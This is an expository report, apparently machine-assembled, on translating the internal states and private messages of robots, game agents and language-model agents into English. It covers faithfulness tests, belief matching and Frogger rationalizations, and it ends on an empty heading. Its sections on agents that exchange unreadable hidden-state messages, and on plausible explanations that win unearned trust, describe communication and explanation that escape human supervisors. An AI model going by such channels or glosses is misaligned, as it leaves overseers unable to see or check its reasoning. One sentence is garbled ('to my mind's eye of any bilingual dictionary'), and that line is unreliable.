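# Translating the latent states of non-linguistic agents into natural language

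## What it takes to put an agent's internal states into words

Many robots and game-playing programs choose their actions by computing with lists of numbers that nobody can read. Between receiving a camera image and issuing a motor command, the system holds one or more vectors, called its latent state, that summarise what it has inferred about its situation. Translating latent states into natural language means training a second system, a translator, to turn those numbers into sentences describing what they represent, such as "the left door is open" or "the gripper is about to knock over the cup". The agents are non-linguistic, meaning that nobody trained their internal states to represent or produce language.

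The practical reason to put a robot's internal states into words is supervision. The person in charge would like to know what the robot predicts will happen before it moves, and can't learn that from a few hundred decimals. Some systems already provide such descriptions. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) got a model to describe the outcomes that a robot's software predicted for its candidate plans, including which part of a cup the gripper would grasp. But a modern language model can write a plausible description of almost any scene, including details that were never in the numbers it received. Most of the difficulty is therefore in determining whether a description was translated from those numbers or guessed.

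### From camera image to imagined future

The agents that matter most here contain a world model, a learned model that predicts how the situation will change given the agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical design into an encoder, a model of the dynamics, a reward predictor and sometimes a decoder. The encoder compresses an observation, such as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image containing 12,288 numbers, into a latent state that typically has between 32 and 256 numbers.

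Dreamer is a well-documented family of such agents. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third generation, which learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration and collected diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without any human data. Its latent state has two parts. One part, h, is a running memory of what has happened so far. The other, z, summarises the present moment, and the agent samples it from a probability distribution that the encoder computes. When the agent takes an action a, three computations follow, with a prime marking the next moment:

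- The memory updates from the old latent state and the action: h′ = f(h, z, a).
- The dynamics model predicts the next summary from memory alone, before any new image arrives: ẑ′ ~ p(ẑ′ | h′).
- The new image x′ arrives, and the encoder computes the summary with the image in hand: z′ ~ q(z′ | h′, x′).

Training moves the prediction ẑ′ towards the encoder's result z′ by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Once the predictions are good, the system can run without new images for a while. It uses ẑ′ in place of z′, picks another action, and repeats, producing a chain of predicted states called an imagined rollout. Dreamer's policy, the network that picks actions, learns from imagined rollouts with a prediction horizon of 16 steps.

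The decoder turns a latent state back into an image. Researchers train it to reconstruct what the camera saw, and can then apply it to both current and predicted states. Given five images from an unseen video and the full list of actions, Hafner and colleagues' model predicted the next 45 frames of a maze or of a four-legged robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) decode the imagined *Minecraft* sequences of a later Dreamer model so that people can look at them.

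Reconstruction also affects what the latent state contains. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that a loss on pixels forces all information about the observation to pass through the model's hidden state. A latent state trained this way may therefore encode the colour of a wall even if no task has ever involved walls. Some world models have no decoder. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games, learned latent states that serve only to predict reward, value and policy. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the next latent state without producing an image.

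That difference matters for translation because decoded frames offer a shortcut. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text, can describe what is happening in them. This requires a decoder, and the VLM describes the decoded picture rather than the latent state itself, so anything the decoder blurred or invented can affect the description.

### No dictionary

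Language models are easier to caption because they already turn their internal vectors into text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods in which a researcher can copy a vector from one run of a language model into a second run of the same model and prompt it for a description, with no further training. The description may not be reliable. A robot's world model turns its internal vectors into predicted states, rewards and perhaps pixels instead of text.

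Someone has to link the agent's internal states to words, but the paired examples needed to do this are missing. Dreamer-type world models learn from images, actions and rewards, without accompanying text. Wu and colleagues had to annotate their robot's behaviour by hand before a VLM could learn to narrate it.

A VLM and a world model also use different internal codes, and no rule fixes what each coordinate of a latent vector represents. Zidan and colleagues list learning latent dimensions that correspond to interpretable physical factors as an open problem in the field. They also list drift, in which the latent space shifts as training continues. A translator fitted to earlier latent states may therefore misread later ones.

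The deepest trouble, to my mind's eye of any bilingual dictionary, would remain even with unlimited annotation.

An agent's latent code and English may draw different distinctions. In DreamerV2, the latent code z consisted of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which allows 32³² combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Training kept whatever distinctions helped with prediction and reconstruction. Two values of z might differ in how a half-full bag of crisps will sag when a gripper lifts it by one corner. English has no word for that difference, so a translator can only pick the nearest phrase and lose the distinction.

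People also have words for things that an agent's latent state may capture poorly, such as which way an object is turned. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested three world models using probes, small models that learn to predict a physical quantity from a frozen latent state. In a simulated task with a cube, the probes estimated the cube's orientation poorly for all three. To mention the orientation, a translator working from such a latent state will need another source of information.

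### Accuracy, faithfulness and reliance

Suppose a robot faces two doors. Its latent state records that the left door is open and that the wall is blue, but nothing about a ball, which is out of the camera's view. In training, the ball lay behind the left door in 90% of episodes and behind the right door in the rest, regardless of the wall's colour or which door was open. Researchers train a translator on latent vectors, each paired with a person's description of the scene. The translator learns to output "there is a ball behind the left door", and it is right 90% of the time.

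A description is accurate if it is true of the present or future world, and the translator does well by that standard. A description is faithful if it reports information in the latent state rather than something the translator added. The translator's sentence fails this second test completely, because the ball it mentions came from the annotations. If the researchers started placing the ball at random behind either door, the translator would keep producing the same sentence and would be right 50% of the time.

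"The wall is blue" is both accurate and faithful, but it may still be useless as an explanation, because the policy might choose the same action in front of a green wall. Reliance is whether the agent's choice of action depended on the content described. In this report, a gloss is a plausible description that the latent state does not support or that the agent did not rely on. The ball sentence is a gloss because the latent state does not support it. The wall sentence would be a gloss if it were given as the reason the robot went left when the wall's color did not affect that choice.

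The most useful translation is sometimes a false sentence. If a robot's latent state records the left door as open when it is shut, then "the left door is open" is inaccurate about the world but faithful to the state, and it explains why the robot is about to drive into the door. An evaluation that scores only accuracy would penalize the translator for it.

In real systems too, a faithful description of an agent's internal state can include information that the agent doesn't use well. In a simulated navigation task, *LeWorldModel* matched or outperformed a rival model on every probe of physical state but planned worse.

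The problem is sharper for imagined rollouts, the sequences of future states that a world model predicts. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compares these predicted states with the states the models' encoders compute once the real images arrive. (The paper calls a model "faithful" when its dynamics match the world's, which is closer to accuracy as this report uses the word.) One agent, TD-MPC2, had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, working from images. Ten steps ahead, its predictions scored 29.6%, where 100% is perfect agreement. Giving the model the true velocities raised the score to 80.8% but hardly changed the reward it earned. The tasks were deliberately simple, so this is a counterexample rather than a general law. But it means that good performance is poor evidence that an agent's predictions, or a caption of them, are correct.

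Dreamer presents a plainer difficulty. Hafner and colleagues state that the third generation selects its actions "without lookahead". Its policy is trained on rollouts beforehand but does not use them when it acts. Someone could generate a rollout at the moment of action and caption it accurately, but the caption would describe a computation that played no part in the choice.

To test reliance, researchers therefore have to change the relevant part of the latent state and observe whether the action changes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran a similar test on IRIS, a world model trained on the Atari game *Breakout*. Zhang shifted its hidden states along the directions that probes had associated with the ball and the paddle. Larger shifts produced larger changes in the model's predictions, and shifts along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts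 along the ball directions. This is evidence about what the world model uses to make predictions, not about what the policy uses to choose actions. A big enough shift in an arbitrary direction might also disturb the predictions, so a comparison with random directions would have made the result stronger.

### What the latent state adds, in bits

We measure faithfulness by how much the translator's log loss drops when it is given the latent state. The percentage of correct sentences is not an adequate measure, as the ball example shows. The translator assigns probabilities to possible answers, and its log loss for each case is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The loss is small for confident correct answers and large for confident errors.

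Take a translator that always gives the left door a probability of 0.9. It pays 0.152 bits when the ball is on the left and 3.322 bits when it is on the right. The average over training episodes is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

The entropy of the ball's position is 0.469 bits, which is the lowest average loss anyone can reach knowing only the 90% figure. The lowest loss with the latent state is also 0.469 bits, a drop of zero, because the latent state contains no information about the ball. If it recorded the ball's position, the loss could fall to zero, a drop of 0.469 bits. For the wall, suppose that half the episodes have blue walls and half have green. A translator's lowest average loss is then 1 bit without the latent state and zero with it, so the drop is 1 bit.

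Written generally, with y for the correct answer, z for the latent state and c for everything else the translator receives (the question, say, or the robot's instructions), the measure is

gain = E[−log₂ q₀(y | c)] − E[−log₂ q₁(y | c, z)],

where E denotes the average over test cases, q₁ is a translator trained with the latent state and q₀ is one trained without it. The second translator, q₀, is the no-latent control: a comparison in which the translator gets everything except the latent state, to show what the latent state adds. It must have the same training examples and the same annotations, since those are where the 90% came from.

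*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides the theory behind this. It defines the usable information that one variable holds about another as the amount by which knowing the first reduces the best expected log loss that a given family of predictors can achieve on the second. Usable information is zero when the two variables are independent and, unlike Shannon's mutual information, depends on the family of predictors. For example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with its plain text but gives no usable information about it to a reader who cannot break the cipher.

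A latent state can hold information that a linear probe misses. In one layer of DIAMOND, another of the world models that Zhang probed, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position did worse than always guessing the average. Its R² was −0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than that guess. A small neural network reached 0.91 on the same layer. A gain of zero therefore means that this kind of translator found nothing, though a stronger one might find something.

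*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for handling the other inputs, c. The method trains one probe on the baseline information together with the representation, trains a second on the baseline together with a vector of zeros, and subtracts the second score from the first. Both probes need the baseline because a representation that holds only what the baseline lacks could otherwise score below the baseline and appear to add nothing.

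What the baseline should include depends on the claim. Zhang's probes recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly from IRIS, with an R² above 0.999, and nearly as well from the raw pixels. For the ball's horizontal position, R² was 0.85 from IRIS and −1.31 from the raw pixels. If a translator has access to the camera image as well as the latent state, a correct remark about the ball is much better evidence that it read the latent state than a correct remark about the paddle, which it could have got from the image.

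These precautions seem justified, because VLMs can often answer questions about pictures without seeing them. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57–94% with the picture and 49–60% without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that when the images were removed from 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered 2,190 of them correctly. Lucky guesses inflate that count, since many of the questions were yes/no or multiple choice and only one of the five models had to be right. Similar controls in experiments on language models have cast doubt on several translation methods.

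The control is easy to run for a VLM because its language model works without an image. *BTS* (2026) deletes the image from the input and runs the same network to estimate what it would have written anyway. A translator that has only ever received latent states might fail when its input is blanked after training just because a blank input is unfamiliar. That would make the latent state look more informative than it is, so it is safer to train a separate control.

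Correlation can make even a well-run control misleading. Suppose the ball was behind the left door in exactly those episodes where the wall was blue, and that this was now half of them instead of 90%. The entropy of the ball's position would be 1 bit. Because the latent state records the wall, a translator could learn to infer the ball's position from the wall's color. The gain would then be the full bit even if the latent state held no separate record of the ball. Placing the ball at random, independently of the wall, would reveal this inference. The log-loss comparison therefore needs test episodes in which the regularities of training no longer hold.

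## Translating agents' messages by the beliefs they produce

Agents that send each other messages offer a way around the shortage of paired examples. Researchers can train two programs to cooperate in a game and let each pass the other a vector of numbers at every step. By trial and error, the programs develop a private code for these vectors. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, called this code "neuralese" and translated it into short English phrases. Each message was a vector of 64 numbers, as unreadable as any latent state, but one can work out what the listener should conclude from it.

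One test was a driving game in which two cars have to reach their destinations without colliding. Neither car can see the other, so they exchange vectors. Someone looking at the vectors can't tell whether the cars are reporting their exact coordinates at every step or only announcing when they enter and leave a junction.

### Why there is no parallel text

Software that translates French into English usually learns from parallel text, which is the same material in both languages. Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so nobody can write parallel text for them. Researchers could put a robot and a person in the same situation and record what each sends, but the two messages might serve different purposes. If the robot sends its coordinates where a person would type "going now", a translator trained on that pair would wrongly learn that the messages mean the same thing.

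The robot and the person play the same game, and Andreas and colleagues used that game to define meaning. Under their definition, two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, nevertheless class this as translation from parallel data, because the robot messages and the human phrases came from the same games. The disagreement is mostly about what "parallel" means. Belief matching doesn't require robot messages paired with human phrases, but it does require knowing how likely each message and each phrase is in a given situation, which two unconnected sets of text would not provide.

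### From a message to a belief

Let s be the speaker's situation, o whatever the listener can see for itself, and z the robot's message. A listener who knows how often the robot sends z in each situation can reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

β(s | z, o) = p(z | s) p(s, o) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, o),

where the sum runs over every situation s′ the speaker might be in.

Suppose the other car is equally likely to be to the left or right of a junction. The robot sends z 45% of the time when it is on the left and 5% when it is on the right. After receiving z, the listener should believe "left" with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the belief over left and right is (0.9, 0.1).

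The same rule gives a belief for each human phrase, using frequencies estimated from people playing the game. If people type "left" 20% of the time when they are on the left and 5% of the time when they are on the right, the belief for "left" is (0.8, 0.2). If they type "car" half the time wherever they are, the belief for "car" is (0.5, 0.5).

The better translation is the phrase with the smaller Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the robot's belief, given here in nats (about 1.44 bits each):

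- "left": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037 nats
- "car": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats

Belief matching therefore picks "left". A frequency-based translator picks the phrase people use most in the situations where the robot sends z. People type "left" in 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5% of those situations and "car" in 50%, so this translator picks "car", which is useless to the listener.

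The divergence is asymmetric in a way that suits the purpose. A phrase that induced (0.99, 0.01) would be about as close to (0.9, 0.1) as "left" is if we just subtracted the probabilities. But it would score 0.144 nats, roughly four times as bad as "left", because it makes the listener much too sure. A phrase that wrongly ruled out a possible situation would score infinity.

In a real game the listener's own view varies, so the full score averages over contexts. For a robot message z and a phrase w,

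q(z, w) = E[ KL( β(· | z, o) ‖ β(· | w, o) ) | z, w ].

The average gives most weight to situations in which the robot is likely to send z and a person is likely to say w. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

Nobody can sum over every possible situation, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the score by sampling:

1. Draw a few situations (s, o) from the game, and for each one draw some alternatives s′ that the listener could not rule out from o.
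2. For a candidate phrase w, compute how probable z and w are in the true situation and in each alternative. Rescale each set of probabilities to sum to one, which gives the two beliefs.
3. Compute the divergence between them and average over the samples, weighting each by p(z | s) p(w | s).
4. Repeat for every phrase on the list and output the one with the lowest average.

A small network trained on human games supplies p(w | s). The robot's messages depend on its memory as well as on what it currently sees, but a second network was trained to predict them from the current observation alone. This simplified the calculation, but the translation loses anything a message conveyed about earlier events. That would be a serious omission for a latent state built around a running memory, as in Dreamer.

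Belief matching is good at rejecting glosses that are usually correct but overstate the certainty of the latent state. For example, the latent state of the robot facing two doors, treated as a message, leaves a 90% chance that the ball is behind the left door and a 10% chance that it is behind the right. If people mention a ball behind the left door only when there is one, their sentence rules out the right door, so its score is infinite and belief matching rejects it. However, belief matching can't distinguish a sentence about the ball from one about the wall's colour if the two always go together, because both sentences then induce the same belief.

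### True beliefs or right actions

One could instead define a message's meaning by what it makes the listener do. Andreas and colleagues call this the pragmatic approach, in contrast to their own semantic approach, and give an example where the two conflict.

There are three shapes. One has few sides and is large. The other two have many sides, and of these the hexagon is large and the other is small. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker learns which shape is the target, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size.

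"Hexagon" could be translated into the poorer language as "many" or "few". "Many" is true, but the listener would think two shapes equally likely, one of them the hexagon, and would have to guess which lever to pull. "Few" is false, but it guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator designed to get the listener to pull the right lever would therefore choose "few", which would make the listener certain of something false.

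A translator that has learned to output whatever message leads to the right action might be fine for two machines that only need to cooperate. But a person supervising a robot wants to know what its messages convey and may have to predict what it will do in some other task, so I would not want them to rely on such a translator. Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic approach for much the same reason.

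### What the criterion guarantees

The obvious worry is that accurate beliefs will come at the price of bad decisions. Proposition 1 of the paper limits the damage. It concerns a simple game with one message and one action, and a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the action and on what the two players observe. The listener is rational, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the translation scores q ≤ D, then

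reward with translation ≥ reward with a shared language − √(2D).

The proof bounds the expected reward the listener loses by acting on the phrase's belief instead of the robot's. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two beliefs, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing the robot's belief with the phrase's changes the expected reward of a fixed action by at most δ. Switching to the best action under the phrase's belief can't lower the expected reward under that belief. Changing back to the robot's belief lowers the expected reward by at most another δ, so the total loss is at most 2δ. Pinsker's inequality gives δ ≤ √(KL/2), so the loss in each context is at most √(2KL). By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over contexts is at most √(2D).

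In the junction example, the bound for "left" is 0.27. If the task is to guess which side the car is on, the actual loss is zero, because the listener guesses left either way. For "car", the bound is 0.86, and a listener who tosses a coin loses 0.4. In the shapes game, translating "hexagon" as "many" gives D = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and a bound of 1.18, which is more than the whole reward. The theorem limits the loss only when D is below 0.5.

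The published proof also has a step that isn't rigorous. It averages the divergence over contexts in which both z and w are likely, but it averages the reward over all of the listener's observations. These averages agree when the listener's observations are unrelated to the speaker's situation, but in many games the observations and the situation are related.

Proposition 2 concerns people who use different strategies. For example, some drivers might report absolute positions and others positions relative to a landmark. The proposition assumes that no two groups use the same messages and that the robot's strategy corresponds exactly to one group's, so that q is zero for that group's phrases and positive for everyone else's. Belief matching will then translate every robot message into that group's phrases, however rare they are, whereas a frequency-based translator would favour the majority's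 phrases. Exact correspondence between a robot's strategy and a person's is a strong assumption, so I read this as an explanation of why belief matching can choose rare phrases, not as a guarantee about real data.

### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, both players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. The human phrases for these games came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. For the third, a driving game, the researchers paid pairs of online workers to play on small grid maps, using messages of one to three words. They collected 382 games and kept 100 for testing.

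A guessing game tested whether a translation conveyed the right belief. The listener reads a translated message, sees two possible situations, and guesses which one the speaker was in. For translations into English, the listener was a simple model that ignores word order, fitted to the human data to simulate a person. It agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving. If those were also choices between two options, guessing would give 50% agreement, so 77% is only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The simulated listener also learned from the same sort of human data as the translator, so the two may share mistakes that a real reader would notice.

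In the colour and bird tasks, belief matching beat both random phrases and the frequency-based method, which the paper calls direct translation. With colours, the simulated listener did slightly better on translated robot messages than on messages from people. The robots had apparently found a more effective way to describe colours, which still worked after translation.

Driving was harder:

| Translation method | Robot to English: correct guesses | English to robot: correct guesses | Reward | Completion rate |
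|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Direct | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Belief matching | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.67 |

Belief matching scores highest in both directions, but 0.57 is not much better than chance. Robots guessing from each other's untranslated messages scored 0.85, and the simulated listener scored 0.77 on messages from people. Translation into English lost most of what the robots conveyed to each other. The paper's table has no error bars, and direct translation scored below chance, so I wouldn't put much weight on differences of a few points.

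The reward figures test only whether a robot can use what a person says. The researchers replayed a recorded human game, translated the person's messages into neuralese, and let the robot respond. Because the person's side was recorded, the robot's messages had no effect on it. Two robots with a shared code earned 1.93, so belief matching recovered about a third of the difference in reward between random messages and a shared code.

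### What a fixed list of phrases leaves out

The translator chooses from a list of phrases and can't compose its own sentences. The list contained 50 common two-word phrases for the birds, single words for the colours, and, for the driving game, messages that people had sent more than three times. If a robot message means "turning left, but only if you wait", and no driver typed anything like that often enough, the translator returns the nearest phrase on the list and can't join "left" to "wait". The bird translations mostly described coarse attributes such as size and colour. The robots may have been conveying nothing subtler, but a list of 50 phrases could hardly have shown it if they were.

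Choosing from a list of phrases keeps the translator from adding details of its own, and the winning phrase's score, q, indicates how poor the fit is. A system could decline to translate when even the best phrase has a high q.

Levy and colleagues instead generated whole sentences. Their agents played a picture-guessing game in which the sender described an image with six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver picked it out of ten candidates. The researchers then trained a translation system on agent messages and English image captions, without indicating which message went with which caption. The system learned partly by back-translation, in which it translates a text into the other language and learns to recover the original from the translation.

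The translations were fluent and often identified the main object. On BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with reference texts, they scored between 6.08 and 9.21 depending on the game, compared with 0.071 for messages from untrained agents. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions. On CLIP, which rates how well a text fits an image, the best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of the untrained agents' messages. One translation described an image adequately but then added "and a mouse", though the image contained no mouse. The researchers suspect the system was padding its sentences to the length of a typical caption.

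All these scores compare the translation with the picture or its captions, so they could reward a good caption that the message didn't support. This matters most in the hardest game, where every candidate showed the same kind of object, such as ten pictures of giraffes. The researchers hypothesize that agents there signalled low-level features like camera angle and background. If so, "a giraffe standing in a field" would score well while missing the point of the message. They leave a faithfulness test to future work: translate a message into English and back, and see whether the receiver can still use it. (Rebuilding the original from the text in this way is another criterion that needs no parallel data.)

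Their results also suggest that each pair of agents develops its own code, so each pair would need its own dictionary of neuralese. When they retrained the agents from a different random start, the translation scores on individual images were uncorrelated with those from the first run.

### When the speaker's situation is hidden

Belief matching assumes that researchers can see or simulate the situations in which agents speak. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) drops that assumption. In its game, the speaker knows where a goal lies on a grid, and the listener has to walk there, losing a point for every step on the way. An outsider sees the messages and the listener's moves, but not the goal or the starting point.

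The outsider can still learn something by assuming that the listener takes a shortest route. If the listener responds to the message 0011 by moving right, right and up on a four-by-four grid, the goal must be in the two right-hand columns and not in the bottom row. Other episodes with the same message rule out more squares, and after enough of them, the remaining squares give the meaning of 0011. This is still semantic translation because it uses the listener's actions as evidence to arrive at a belief about the speaker's situation.

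Cope and McBurney trained a network to make the same inference on a five-by-five grid. It located 12 of the 25 goals exactly, placed another 12 within one step, and missed the last by two. They call the results preliminary, and the conditions were favorable because the network used the same learned policy that had generated the listener's moves, so its assumption about how the listener behaves was correct. In general, several optimal strategies can fit the same observations. A listener that goes up may have been told "go up" or "go to tile 9", and one episode isn't enough to determine which.

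### Language models that exchange hidden states

In the last two years, private codes have returned in much larger systems. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on language-model agents that send each other internal vectors instead of text, mainly to save time and avoid losing information. Because these agents are language models, their vectors ought to be easier to translate than a robot's.

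*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. One model writes a plan for a simulated household task, and a second model receives the hidden states behind the plan instead of its words. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the second agent completed 70.5% of the familiar types of task, compared with 64.3% when it read the plan as text and 62.1% with no message. The researchers also trained a sender to compress the message to eight vectors without writing any words, which made sending it up to 24 times faster. They acknowledge that the messages are "not directly human-readable", and for interpretation they offer only plots in which messages about different tasks form separate clusters.

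Better performance doesn't prove that the receiver used what the message conveyed. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) borrow a distinction from earlier work on game-playing agents between positive signalling, where a message carries information about the sender, and positive listening, where the message affects what the receiver does. Signalling can occur without listening, and belief matching concerns only signalling. To test for listening, researchers replace the message with one from a different problem and leave everything else unchanged.

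The results depend on whether the receiver needs the message:

- Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested a system that passes on the key-value cache, the numbers a language model stores for each word it has read. When only the sender knew the relevant facts, the receiver scored 100% with the right cache and 23–25% with one that lacked the answer. On standard benchmarks, which the receiver could attempt alone, using another question's cache made a difference of less than 2.8 points. On one set of medical questions, blanking the cache cost 14.7 points and swapping it cost 0.4.
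- Zhang and Emu found that messages raised a small model's score on hard mathematics problems by 15 points, of which 8.3 remained when the message belonged to a different problem.
- Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, split the facts needed for science questions between two agents. The receiver scored 80.8% with the right message, 72.6% with none and 46.8% with the wrong one.

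An agent can therefore benefit greatly from receiving any well-formed message, whatever its content, and captioning that content would explain little. Gazzaev and colleagues point out that these tests work without translating anything, but a supervisor who learns from them that the content mattered still doesn't know what it was.

Nobody seems to have translated such messages into free text. The closest attempt is in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), where Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to answer set questions about a key-value cache that one agent had sent to another. They used artificial episodes in which they knew every private fact. The network was 99.5% accurate on whether a given fact was in the message and 99.3% accurate on private values. A version given only the questions scored 50.0% and 25.3%, so the answers came from the cache.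 Deleting the part of the cache that corresponded to the private value cut accuracy on that value to 2.5%.

Like the phrase lists of 2017, this reader chooses among prewritten answers, so it can confirm that a message contains a fact only if the supervisor thought to ask about it.

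## Explanations learned from people who think aloud while playing

Researchers can also get paired examples by having people play the agent's game and explain each move out loud. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues did this in *Rationalization* (2017) with *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. They used the recordings to train a network that gives an everyday reason for each move a program makes.

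The researchers define rationalization as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and they accept that the explanation need not reflect how the agent decided. They also point out that standard learning algorithms don't learn to play *Frogger* the way people do. A person's reason for jumping left may therefore have little to do with why the program does.

### Collecting reasons and learning to generate them

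For the 2017 paper, 12 people on three continents recorded themselves playing and talking, then matched their transcribed remarks to their moves. This produced 225 pairs. A follow-up by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, built the recording into the game. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the reason, and the player could correct the text immediately or while stepping through a replay at the end. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 reasons. (The second paper prefers the term "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.)

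The network is an encoder-decoder, a design common in machine translation. The encoder reads a sequence of symbols, and the decoder writes a sequence of words, giving some input symbols more weight than others as it goes. In the 2019 system, the input is the game board written out as symbols, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.

The agent's move is the only part of the input that the agent computed, and anyone watching the screen could have written the input down. Both papers nevertheless describe the method as translating the agent's internal representations. The *Frogger* program discussed in the 2019 paper learned by tabular Q-learning, which builds a table of the future reward to expect from each action in each state. The program uses these values, called Q-values, to choose its moves, but the rationale generator never receives them. If one frog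 moved right because that action had the highest Q-value and another moved right at random, the generator would have no basis for giving them different reasons. The text also comes after the move, so it can't have influenced the move, whereas the reasoning that some agents write before acting might.

The generator does not use the agent's latent states, so anything it gets right comes from the board, the move and the habits of human players. This makes it in effect a control for a latent-state translator, but there is no such translator to compare it with.

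### How accurate the reasons were

Free-form explanations are hard to mark because there are many good ways to explain one move. In 2017, the researchers therefore turned their 225 pairs into a grammar, whose rules determine which sentences suit a move, given the board before and after it. They trained the network on sentences from this grammar and held back a fifth of the examples for testing. They marked each output by finding the closest sentence in the grammar and checking whether that sentence came from the right rule.

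The network chose the right rule in 77.7%, 68.7% and 80.0% of cases on maps with 25%, 50% and 75% obstacles. Always using the most common rule was right 17–20% of the time, and picking random sentences scored zero. The researchers discarded outputs that didn't closely resemble any grammar sentence. The paper doesn't make clear whether those were counted as errors. If they weren't, the network's scores somewhat overstate its accuracy.

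These figures show that the network learned to match reasons to situations, but they measure only how often its answers agreed with what the researchers' grammar would produce. Even if the network scored 100%, we would learn nothing from its answers about why the program moved.

### Which reasons people preferred

The 2017 paper also tested whether people liked the reasons. Fifty-three people imagined living under a protective dome and relying on robots to cross a version of the *Frogger* course to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots making the same moves. One gave generated reasons for its moves, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers representing the value of each action.

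When participants ranked the robots by satisfaction, the one that gave reasons came first most often, and the one with numbers came last most often. The differences between all pairs of robots were statistically significant. One participant said the reasons helped them "get into" the robot's mind, and another said it felt "like a friend rather than a robot". The robots moved identically, so these impressions came entirely from the text.

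In 2019, 128 people rated reasons for five moves on four qualities: whether they inspired confidence, sounded human, justified the move and made it understandable. Generated reasons scored higher on all four than reasons drawn at random from the players' recordings, but lower than human reasons that three researchers had picked as the best. By the paper's own account, the random baseline is easy to beat, because a random reason might mention objects that aren't there.

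The more revealing comparison was between two versions of the generator. The focused version received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, because the Q-learning program could play well with a limited view. The complete version received the whole board. For the same jump to the left, the focused version's reason was that the frog could get onto the next log, while the complete version's was a longer story about logs that would not arrive in time. Sixty-five new participants compared the two:

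| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

People thus preferred the generator that could cite things outside the program's window, even for diagnosing a mistake. One participant wanted the complete version to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But a Q-learning program with a small window would not have reasoned about distant logs, so someone trying to fix that reasoning would be looking for a fault that didn't exist.

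The moves in the 2019 videos came from human players, who could see the whole board, so the complete version may have described the players more accurately. The study measured how people react to such text, but none of the text explained a decision made by a program.

### Rapport and unearned trust

Ehsan and colleagues make a reasonable case for rationalization. People often lack conscious access to the causes of their own behaviour, and when pressed they make up a plausible explanation, which others accept as some insight into their minds. Someone working beside a search-and-rescue robot needs a quick answer in ordinary words, and "the action had the highest Q value" would be true but wouldn't help most people. The researchers expect rationalizations to build rapport and make people more willing to use a robot. They acknowledge that rationalizations sacrifice some accuracy for speed, and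 that more accurate explanations may have to supplement them.

A reason that mentions a nearby car can help a viewer follow the game, but it can mislead a viewer who treats it as the cause of the move. If a bug makes the frog jump right whenever it has two lives left, the generator will still produce a reason that mentions a car or a log instead of the bug. That reason could raise confidence in a faulty program as easily as in a sound one. The 2017 paper leaves open how inaccurate rationalizations can become before people lose confidence. If they can become very inaccurate, a supervisor's confidence is a poor safeguard against faulty programs.

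Ehsan and Riedl (2021), two members of the team, later warned in *Explainability Pitfalls* that explanations can do harm even when nobody intends to deceive. In their case study, people again watched three robots that behaved identically, one of which displayed its Q-values without labels. Participants with a background in AI rated this robot as more intelligent although they understood it least, and some expected to be able to act on the numbers later. Participants without that background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The Q-values were genuine, so even faithful information can produce unwarranted trust if nobody can interpret it.

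### Language models that explain behaviour

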